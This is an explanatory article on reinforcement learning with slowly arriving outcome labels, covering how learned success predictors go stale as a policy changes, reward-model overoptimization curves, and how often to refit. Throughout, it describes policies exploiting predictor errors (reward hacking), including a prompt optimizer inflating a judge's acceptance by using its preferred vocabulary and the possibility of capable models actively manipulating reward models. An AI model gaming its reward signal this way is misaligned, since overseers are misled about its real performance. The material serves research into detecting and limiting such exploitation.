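# Slow outcome labels and refitting success predictors during training

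## Training on predicted success while the real outcome is pending

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times and receives a number called the reward for each attempt. Training makes the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards more likely. This works best when the reward arrives soon after the attempt, but for much of the work that companies now give to AI agents, the real result comes weeks or months later. In those cases, developers can train the system on results predicted by a second model, which is fitted on older cases. Because the system keeps changing while new results are pending, the second model reflects what earlier versions did. The obvious remedy is to retrain the second model on newer results, but how often this is worthwhile and how much it helps are still in dispute.

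The system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text or the next tool call. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. If four rollouts of the same task earn rewards of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, a common training method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each reward. It then adjusts the model to make the actions in the two better rollouts more probable and those in the two worse ones less probable. Each such adjustment is called an update, and training needs a great many of them.

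### A sale that takes 90 days

For example, an agent might write sales proposals. It studies a customer's file, drafts a proposal and sends it, which ends the rollout. The rollout succeeds if the customer signs within 90 days. A success is known as soon as the customer signs, but a failure is certain only on day 90. The outcome label is the recorded real result, and the label latency is the time between the end of the rollout and the moment the label is known. The latency is therefore 4 days if the customer signs on day 4, and 90 days for every failure.

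Training moves much faster than that. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described producing a new version of its coding model every five hours from the reactions of real users. For another model, which suggests code to programmers, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next step. Speed matters because the standard estimate of which way to adjust a policy is unbiased only if the actions came from the policy being adjusted. Such data is called on-policy, and it stops being on-policy once the policy is updated.

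A sales team that produces a new model version every five hours would go through 432 versions during a 90-day wait for outcome labels. Waiting for all the labels before each update would limit the team to about four updates a year, while training on labels as they arrive would mean updating version 433 based on the outcomes of version 1's actions.

Waiting for the real outcome works when the delay is short. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents forecast events due to resolve the next day. The system stored the forecasts at 20:00, looked up the outcomes and filled in the rewards at 20:30 the following evening, and then updated the policy. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. Other sales research avoids the wait by choosing a task that ends sooner. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller agent haggles over several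 products and earns its reward when the negotiation closes. Its average reward rose from −0.329 to +0.407 over training. That approach doesn't work for a signature that depends on the customer's budget meeting next month, because the outcome is still unknown when the conversation ends.

Long delays are common outside sales too. According to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), engineers can observe the satisfaction of a platform's users only through sparse, noisy behaviour over days or weeks. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put agents in charge of buying for a simulated food wholesaler and graded them once, after 90 simulated days. Restaurants that received short deliveries cut their orders weeks later, and only 3 of 16 leading models earned more than a fixed buying rule. Because the wholesaler is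 simulated, the researchers could replay any morning and see the consequences at once, which the seller of real proposals cannot do.

### Fitting a success predictor and using it as the reward

A success predictor is a learned model that estimates, when a rollout ends, how likely the real outcome is to be good. Write h for the record of the rollout (the customer's file, the agent's steps, the finished proposal) and z for the outcome label, 1 for a signature and 0 for none. The predictor's output is an estimate of

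p(h) = Pr(z = 1 | h).

*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for every step of an agent's work and calls it the Success Value. The sales agent needs only the estimate for the complete record. At that point the agent has finished acting, and only what the customer will do is still unknown.

Developers fit the predictor on past cases with known labels. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy,

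loss = −[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)].

A forecast of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the customer signs and 1.61 if not, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The average loss over many cases is lowest when forecasts match frequencies, so if 3 in 10 proposals of a certain kind won a signature, the best forecast for that kind is 0.3. A common check is the Brier score, the average of (p − z)². Where 20 percent of customers sign, a predictor that always returns 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.16, and a useful one must score below that. Liu and colleagues build this comparison into training by giving their predictor's estimates less weight when it improves less on the constant forecast.

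Once the predictor is fitted, training can continue without waiting for the real outcome. If the predictor returns 0.31 for a finished proposal, the agent's reward is 0.31. The real label is recorded when it arrives, and a later refit can use it. Refitting means training the predictor again, wholly or in part, on newer or reweighted data. The refit period is the time, or the amount of policy training, between refits.

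In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) describe agents that write machine-learning experiments. The experiments take a long time to run, so a model predicts their scores. Each predicted score equals the true score plus random noise and a bias that is the same whenever the same work comes up. Noise makes each update less precise, but smaller steps can contain it. Bias is worse because, in the bound they prove on how close training gets to the best policy, the bias term shrinks neither with more training nor with smaller steps. Under GRPO, an error common to all proposals would do no harm, since subtracting the group average removes it. But if the predictor scores a certain sort of proposal too highly, such as those with long lists of reference customers, every update pushes the policy toward writing more of them. Yang and colleagues run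 the real experiments for about a tenth of their groups to measure the bias as it changes. The sales team can't check its predictor this way because each customer's outcome takes 90 days to arrive.

Companies and laboratories already train on predicted success before the real outcome is known. At the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, a language model edits the instructions that a second agent follows to tune advertising settings, and the relevant results accumulate over seven days. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, fitted a predictor on about 12 million past user records, froze it, and used its estimates, which draw on the first day's reactions, as the reward. Their composite measure of economic value rose by 0.052 percent in live tests, where they consider anything above 0.01 percent meaningful. When they trained the predictor and policy together in a single stage, the measure fell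 by 0.039 percent. Updating the predictor alongside the policy is therefore not always better than freezing it, though the comparison covers only one platform and one method of joint training.

Citations take years to accumulate. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which of the two had more citations, then rewarded a second model for research ideas that the judge preferred. The judge used as the reward picked the more cited paper in 80.9 percent of pairs published after its training period, which is good evidence that it remains accurate over time on papers by human scientists. The evidence about the trained model's ideas is weaker. Three other language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of the same model before training 81.5 percent of the time, but no one has carried out the ideas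 or measured their citations.

Predicting success is easier with fresh labels. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) stop a rollout early when their predictor is confident how it will end, and use the predicted outcome as the reward. This cut training computation by up to 47.3 percent with almost no loss in performance. Their predictor compares each rollout with a batch of finished, labelled rollouts of the same task, but the sales agent's recent batches are not yet fully labelled.

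### Models of human preferences

A success predictor is one kind of reward model, the general name for a learned model that scores outputs for training. The best-known kind predicts human preferences. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one, which takes seconds for one pair and perhaps days for a large batch. Developers then fit a score r under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

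Pr(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A success predictor's output of 0.31, by contrast, is an estimated probability of a real outcome, which a company can check against its signed contracts.

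The formula also works on outcomes. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took past ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher click rate as preferred. A model fitted on these pairs ranked similar texts better than one fitted to predict the click rate directly. They would rather have used purchases, but these are so rare that the data are too noisy. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the language model they trained on this reward achieved a click rate 6.7 percent higher than that of a model trained to imitate good ads.

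Most experiments on reward models nonetheless use preferences, for a practical reason. To check whether a reward model stays accurate, a researcher has to measure what it is meant to predict repeatedly during training, for many model sizes and settings. This is already expensive with preferences, and each round of measurements would take another 90 days if the researcher used 90-day outcomes instead.

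### KL divergence, overoptimization and the gold model

These experiments need to measure how far training has moved a policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum, over all actions, of the new policy's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. If the old policy opens half its proposals with a discount and half with a case study, and the new one opens 60 percent with a discount and 40 percent with a case study, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the new policy opens 90 percent with a discount, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Divergences add up over a text, so an average of 0.02 nats per word piece comes to 10 nats over a proposal of 500 word pieces.

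Overoptimization means training against a predictor past the point where its score tracks the true result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it inexpensively by using a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of the true result. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then fitted smaller reward models, the proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these labels. Next, they optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. The proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

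They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. For best-of-n the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, and with d for its square root the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gain is largest when picking from about 12 answers and is gone by about 1,400. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd. Gao and colleagues suggest that one cause is a pattern in the training data that later stops holding. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Jiang and colleagues saw the same tendency in their ads and subtracted a penalty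 for long texts.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to test how much more labels help. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. From 600 comparisons to 300,000, the square root of log M rises by only about 40 percent, and the measured peaks closely fitted a curve of that shape. More labels therefore justify moving the policy only slightly further. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, so their results support the shape of the curve better than any particular limit for a training run.

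The gold model has a more basic limitation as a substitute for slow labels. It returns a complete label within moments, and the truth that label represents never changes. Experiments of this kind can show how a policy comes to exploit a predictor, but neither of these two involved waiting for a label, so any conclusion about a 90-day sale is an inference.

### The responses to slow labels

Developers have four main ways to respond. They can refit the predictor often on the current policy's results. They can limit how far the policy moves and reweight old labels to better match the new policy. They can correct for labels that are still incomplete, such as the label for a proposal that is unsigned on day 30. Or they can find labels that arrive sooner, from early signals such as a customer's reply, from past events with known outcomes, or from simulations. People who favour different approaches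 disagree about how often refitting is worthwhile when the newest complete labels describe a policy from three months ago. They also disagree about whether a refit stops the policy from exploiting the predictor or gives it a new set of errors to exploit.

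## How a predictor goes out of date as the policy changes

A success predictor is stale when its errors on the current policy's work have grown since developers fitted it. There are three causes. Training may lead the policy to produce kinds of work missing from the labelled data. The link between work and outcome may change, so that a proposal that would have won a signature in spring fails in autumn. Training also makes high-scoring work more common, and with it the predictor's overestimates. The sales team can spot new kinds of work immediately by reading the proposals, but can confirm the other two causes only from real outcomes.

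### Work that the labelled data do not contain

Suppose the sales agent at first writes proposals of 2 to 4 pages, and the team fits its predictor on those. Customers sign the 4-page proposals more often, so the predictor scores longer proposals higher, and training makes the agent write longer ones. Some weeks later the agent is writing 6 to 8 pages, but the labelled data contain no proposals of that length, so the predictor has to extrapolate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where optimizing the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

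As training changes the policy, its behaviour moves away from the behaviour in the predictor's data. This policy drift is a form of what *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) calls virtual drift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input does not. In real drift, that probability changes.

More labels from the old policy do not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why for models of human preferences, and the argument works equally well for success predictors. Let L₁(θ) be the average loss of a predictor with parameters θ on the first policy's rollouts, and Lₖ(θ) its average loss on those of a later policy. Let θ₁ be the parameters that minimize L₁, and θₖ those that minimize Lₖ.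 With more and more labels from the first policy, the fitted predictor's loss on that policy's work approaches L₁(θ₁), the lowest value that this class of model can reach. But training now needs scores for the later policy's work, and there, by the definition of θₖ,

Lₖ(θ₁) ≥ Lₖ(θₖ).

More labels do not shrink the difference between the two sides. A predictor fitted on the first policy's work is in general an inconsistent estimate of θₖ, meaning that it does not approach the right value even with unlimited data. This error carries over to the policy's updates, so the policy may not converge to the best one even with unlimited labels and training.

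The two sides are equal if some setting of the parameters gives the true probability for every possible rollout, because that setting minimizes both losses. If no setting does, they generally differ. In an invented example, the predictor can only fit a straight line to the number of pages. The first policy writes 2 or 4 pages equally often, and the later one writes 6 or 8.

| Pages | True signing rate | Best line for the first policy | Best line for the later policy |
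|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first line is exactly right on the first policy's work, so no test on that work could reveal a problem. On the later policy's work, it predicts an average signing rate of 0.45, but the true rate is still 0.25. Its cross-entropy loss there is 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the best line. Worse, its slope has the wrong sign, so training on it would keep making the proposals longer while fewer customers signed them.

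The argument may be weaker for a large neural network, which can represent far more than a straight line. Ackermann and colleagues treat true human preferences as generally lying outside the model class, which is plausible but hard to check. Even so, a flexible model has a related problem, because many parameter settings fit a finite set of short proposals equally well and disagree about long ones. In principle the first policy would eventually write some long proposals too, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a behaviour can have positive probability and still be too rare to appear in any realistic number of samples. If the first policy writes an eight-page proposal once in a million attempts, the team will have no labels for proposals of that length.

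Ackermann and colleagues also demonstrate the decay in a small simulation. An action is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over it, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. At first the model accurately ranks pairs of the policy's actions, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy changes. The true reward improves for a while and then worsens. To correct for this, they reweight the old labeled examples to resemble the new policy's actions.

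### A changed link between work and outcome

Suppose the agent has not changed, but a competitor halves its prices in June. Customers who signed 30 percent of 4-page proposals in May sign 15 percent in July, and the predictor still returns 0.30. This is real drift. Freezing the policy doesn't protect against it, and reweighting the May labels doesn't help either, because they are now wrong for every kind of proposal. The agent could also cause such a change itself, for instance if customers tire of receiving the same case study from it every quarter.

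The link can also change while customers stay the same, if the predictor scores unfinished work. Write s for an unfinished record, f for a way of finishing it, and π(f | s) for the probability that the policy finishes it that way. The chance of success from s is

Q(s) = Σ π(f | s) · p(s, f), summed over all ways of finishing,

where p(s, f) is the chance of success for the completed record. Q therefore changes whenever the policy does, even if p stays fixed. Say that a half-written proposal leads to a signature 35 percent of the time if the agent goes on to add a price table, and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. An early version adds the table in one case out of five, which makes the half-written proposal worth 0.11. A later version adds it nine times out of ten, and the same half-written proposal is worth 0.32. A predictor fitted on the early version's results would mark down a perfectly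 good start.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, defines each step's score as the expected result if the current policy takes the remaining steps, so he keeps each new policy close to the one whose rollouts the predictor was fitted on. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) measures each step's progress under a separate "prover policy", which takes the remaining steps instead, and argues that this works best when the prover differs from the policy in training. If the prover stays fixed, the quantity to be predicted also stays fixed, but it then measures how well the prover could finish the work.

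The sales team avoids the problem as long as it scores only finished proposals and the agent takes no further part in the sale. If newer versions of the agent answer customers' questions during the 90 days, the proposal is in effect an unfinished task, and its chance of success depends on which version writes the replies.

### Selection of the predictor's overestimates

Suppose every proposal in a batch has a true signing probability of 0.30, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. A proposal picked at random scores 0.30 on average. The highest-scoring of 4 scores 0.35 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 scores 0.43, though all the proposals are equally likely to be signed. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse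 in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way when it makes the higher-scoring rollouts in each group more probable.

Random error of this kind exaggerates progress without reversing it. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the score s is the true value X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed and the noise has mean zero, the average true value at a given score is

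E[X | s] = μ + (s − μ) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

with μ the mean of X. If the noise has a third of the variance of the truth, three quarters of any gain in score is real. The true value still rises whenever the score does. For it to fall, something else has to go wrong, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame the reward model's errors on work outside its training data.

Selection makes those errors more damaging. The predictor will overrate some unfamiliar combinations of length, tone, layout and other proposal features, and underrate others. If the policy drifted at random, it would produce both kinds, and the errors would partly cancel in the average reward. Training moves the policy toward the overrated combinations and away from the underrated ones, so the errors add up. KL divergence does not distinguish random drift from this selection. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to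 a policy increase the divergence without affecting the predicted or true reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

Large overestimates can also occur close to the starting policy. After an optimizer revised a prompt in a production system that Wahi describes, the share of explanations accepted by a judge model rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on distance alone. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that single extreme values are relatively likely, a policy can earn a very high predicted reward at a small KL divergence with no real gain. A success predictor has some protection because it outputs a probability, which cannot exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry score has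 no upper limit.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, argue that a fixed reward model becomes miscalibrated in the regions that optimization visits most. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an update that raises the policy's expected reward also raises the reward model's loss on the policy's new answers, even after subtracting a penalty for KL divergence. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the conditions is that optimization exposes the reward model's errors, which is most of what needs to be shown, and because the loss compares the reward model with its own gradings instead of with human labels.

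Choudhury provides more direct evidence, from an agent whose real success rate could be measured. A language model with 3 billion parameters played ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and its reward came from a predictor fitted on 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps the success rate began to fall, from 82 percent to 70, while the predicted reward on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several predictors on different parts of the data, but their scores all kept rising too, so they didn't reveal the decline. He leaves open how to detect the problem reliably without measuring the success rate. Measuring it in a game takes a lot of computation but little time, whereas the sales team has to wait 90 days for its outcomes.

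### The overoptimization curve

For reinforcement learning, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold model's score in 2022 is

R = d(α − β ln d),

with d, as before, the square root of the KL divergence. It peaks where the slope is zero:

α − β − β ln d = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1).

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at d = exp(2.33), or about 10.3, which is a divergence of about 106 nats. The peak gain is βd, or 3.1. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so a policy that stops at half the peak's divergence keeps 95 percent of that gain, and one that stops at double keeps 92 percent. Farther out, the gain falls steeply. It reaches zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance, where the divergence in this example is 786 nats.

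The peak's position is very sensitive to β. The peak would be at 403 nats if β were 0.25 and at 41 nats if β were 0.35. A team that estimated β from the first few weeks of a run could easily be wrong by that much, so the formula is more useful for understanding why a peak exists than for deciding when to stop.

Gao and colleagues could fit reward models of different sizes by keeping α constant and varying only β. The value of β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, so the peak comes at a greater divergence with a larger reward model. Policy size mattered much less; policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n sampling using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held at up to 60,000. They acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for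 very small changes.

Later work supports the hill shape more strongly than the exact formula. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that adjust the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human ones. Quality rose and then fell as the permitted divergence grew, and with loose limits most runs were at their best after a quarter of the data. The logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the logarithmic formula. These two differ greatly when extrapolated, because the whole gain is lost at twice the peak distance under the quadratic in d and at 2.72 times under the logarithmic formula.

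The same shape appears with newer training methods. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a peak followed by sustained decline for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Aouad and colleagues' square-root limit may explain the initial rise. When labels are plentiful, the limit on the gain is proportional to d, and the early part of the curve is also nearly proportional to d.

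Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n sampling and some related methods, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Which pattern occurs depends on how the predictor's errors relate to the work it scores highly. A sales team therefore can't assume that the first few weeks of training are safe.

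Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may break down for models capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, which their own models were not. Companies now train far more capable policies than the GPT-3 models in those experiments, so this warning matters more than it did in 2022.

### Warnings that arrive one latency late

When outcome labels take 90 days to complete, the newest complete labels describe the policy as it was 90 days ago, so the warning that the policy has passed its peak also comes 90 days late.

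The curve gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain is lost before the labels arrive. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of updates, so d grows in proportion to training time. If the sales agent peaks on day 90, the labels for that day's proposals are complete on day 180. By then d has doubled and, on the logarithmic formula, 39 percent of the gain has gone. If the agent peaks on day 52, the labels are complete on day 142, when the whole gain has gone. In general, the whole gain is lost before the peak's labels are complete if the latency is more than about 1.7 times the time to reach the peak.

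Those labels measure only the policy's peak performance. The decline appears in later labels, and it is hard to distinguish from chance at first because the signing rate changes little near its peak. The team would need about 8,000 labelled proposals from each of the two versions it compares to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the signing rate from 30 to 28 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

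*What Changed?* (2026) measured this lateness in continuous streams of data. Its detector found a changed link between inputs and outcomes after 1,300 samples when labels were immediate, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. Late labels did not affect its detection of changed inputs, which requires no labels. So the sales team can see on the same day that its proposals have grown longer, but it has to wait for outcomes to learn whether customers mind.

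According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate from the labels that have already arrived is out of date, and it can also be biased if the delay or the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the outcome. In the sale, the delay depends on the outcome because successes become known sooner than failures, so every complete label among the proposals sent last month is a success.

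A late warning can also prompt the wrong correction. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) compared malware classifiers with and without drift detectors, which trigger retraining when errors increase. The detectors improved results considerably when labels were immediate, but when labels arrived one day late, the classifiers without detectors did better overall. By the time a detector reacted, the data used for retraining were already out of date. Malware changes quickly, so a day may be a long time. For the sales agent, the effect of the 90-day latency depends on how quickly its own training changes what it writes.

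## Refitting often on the current policy's results

The most direct way to keep a success predictor accurate is to refit it often on outcome labels from the current policy's work. In the straight-line example, no number of labels on short proposals would correct the predictor's score of 0.50 for eight-page ones. The outcomes of 20 eight-page proposals would usually expose the error, because about 4 customers would sign rather than the 10 that the predictor's scores imply.

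Frequent refitting helps because only fresh labels on current behaviour can reveal errors that the policy has just begun to exploit. These labels are unusually informative because training moves the policy toward work that the predictor overrates, so a random sample of its latest rollouts contains many of the errors that would distort the next updates. A short refit period also limits how long the policy trains on each error. Slowing the policy down or reweighting old labels can reduce the damage, but neither provides information about kinds of proposal that no earlier version of the policy wrote.

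The argument depends on labels arriving while the policy still behaves much as it did when it produced the work being labeled. Most of the evidence comes from settings where this holds because labels take only seconds or hours.

### Labels gathered throughout training

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. Three processes ran in parallel. In the first, the agent acted and updated its policy to earn more predicted reward. The second sent pairs of clips from the agent's rollouts to people for comparison. The third kept fitting the reward model to their answers and passed each new version to the agent.

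People gave most of their labels early. For the Atari games, the rate of labelling after T million frames was roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), so it halved after 5 million frames and fell to a tenth after 45 million. Over a run of 50 million frames, this schedule puts about three quarters of the labels in the first half. The researchers wanted a good reward model from the start, but also wanted to adapt it as the agent reached new situations. They fitted the model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the model was no longer training on the first 2,500.

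To test how much the later labels mattered, they collected labels only at the beginning of training. They computed these labels from the true score, with about 5,500 for each game and 700 for each robot task. The agents did poorly. In Pong, a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained agent rarely scores in Pong, so the early labels probably included many lost points and few won ones, and the reward model would have learned little about winning points.

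This is good evidence that a reward model needs some later labels when behaviour changes completely. It is weaker evidence about how often to refit, because the comparison was with labels from an agent that had learned nothing yet, and each result averages only three runs per game or five per robot task. A sales team starts with a competent agent, so its predictor may lose accuracy more slowly. Labels also came very quickly in these experiments. People could produce 5,000 in about five hours of work, and one simulated robot learned backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

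### Weekly refits of preference models

Comparing an assistant's answers takes longer than comparing short clips, and the first large projects refitted about once a week. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe such a cycle at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had found that their reward models were less accurate at choosing between two high-scoring answers. They also split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model supplying the reward gave higher scores than the other. Choudhury's extra predictors gave no such warning in the household game, so agreement between predictors does not prove that a policy is still improving.

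Bai and colleagues attributed both problems to a shortage of labelled answers with high scores. A policy trained to maximize the score produces such answers, so they used it to collect more. In each round, they trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, fitted new reward models, and trained new policies instead of continuing with the previous ones. In about five weeks, they added 22,000 comparisons to some 96,000 earlier ones on helpfulness. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, they let crowdworkers talk to several versions at once.

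Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these were also trained on more data with better settings. To separate the causes, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all involved answers from the initial language model. For the second, a third of the comparisons involved answers from the initial model, a third involved answers that an early reward model had picked from several samples, and a third came from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

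The amount of data therefore cannot explain the whole gain. Freshness may not explain all of it either, since the second policy's data also included the answers picked by the early reward model. Bai and colleagues add that their crowdworkers probably improved during the project. The experiment compared weekly rounds with no rounds, so it did not test whether monthly refits would have worked nearly as well.

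Even after refitting, their reward model was least accurate on the newest answers. The final version identified the preferred answer in 74 percent of test pairs from the initial model, 70 percent of pairs of answers picked by the early reward model, and 67 percent of pairs from the weekly rounds. Better answers are harder to tell apart. The policies improved considerably during training, but crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward models' predictions.

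Meta followed a similar schedule for its open chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators delivered more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons on the latest version because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. Meta cites earlier work for this claim and does not measure how quickly accuracy degrades.

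Meta's results also show why each refit becomes harder. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of helpfulness pairs when they judged one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7 percent when they judged the difference negligible or were unsure. If a policy learns to answer well almost every time, annotators will find more of its pairs hard to tell apart, and the reward model will learn less from each comparison.

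Using only the newest data can also cause problems. Up to the third version, Meta updated its policy using only answers sampled from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, so Meta began including the best answers from all previous rounds, which it says solved the problem. Meta was training a policy, but a success predictor fitted only on the latest results could lose old knowledge in the same way. If the sales agent stopped writing two-page proposals for a few months, such a predictor might get worse at predicting how customers respond to them. Keeping old labels protects against this as long as they are still true, but labels from before a competitor's price cut may not be.

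*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds of the same kind for an agent that builds towers in a virtual world. The first round used 55,000 rollouts, and the researchers added the second round's feedback to the first round's before refitting. They concluded that the best way to alternate training with collecting feedback needed further research. The weekly projects did not settle this either, because the pace of annotation determined how often they refit. Wolf and colleagues have since tested repeated rounds under controlled conditions.

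### Refitting after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), compares refit periods more directly. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on choices between pairs of answers. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, made the choices in place of people. This simulator picked between two answers at random, with probabilities calculated from their scores using the Bradley-Terry formula. Training used 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. The researchers measured performance by the win rate, the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's on 1,000 other prompts.

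They compared four versions of training:

| Version | Source of the answers in each choice | When the reward model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Before policy training, on all choices |
| Periodic | The policy from the last refit | Every 400 batches, starting afresh on all choices so far |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch, by a small adjustment |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with pairs selected for uncertainty | After every batch, by a small adjustment |

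In the online version, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator chooses between two of them picked at random. The reward model trains on these choices and then scores the answers. The policy then trains on the pairs the simulator judged and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. It also trains on four ordered pairs for each of 64 further prompts, which the simulator doesn't judge. About three quarters of the pairs in each round therefore have no label, so the policy learns mostly from the reward model's predictions even though labels are available immediately.

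Write p for the reward model's probability that answer Y beats answer Y′, and π(Y) for the policy's probability of writing Y. The update to the policy from each ordered pair is

(p − ½) ∇ ln π(Y) − β ∇KL(anchor ‖ policy).

Changing the policy's parameters in the direction ∇ ln π(Y) makes Y more probable. If p is 0.7, the first term pushes toward Y with a strength of 0.2. Reversing the pair gives p = 0.3, so the first term then pushes away from Y′ with the same strength.

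The second term pulls the policy back toward an anchor, and β sets how strongly. The anchor is a moving average of past versions:

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × new policy.

If η were 0.99, for example, the anchor would move one hundredth of the way to the new policy at each step. This slows the policy's movement but sets no fixed limit on how far it can move in a long run. A penalty on distance from the starting policy, by contrast, increases as the policy moves further away.

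Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could keep a version from before the collapse, or delay it by training more slowly, but both remedies gave worse results than their eventual solution. They added a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the first term:

(p − ½ + ε) ∇ ln π(Y) − β ∇KL(anchor ‖ policy).

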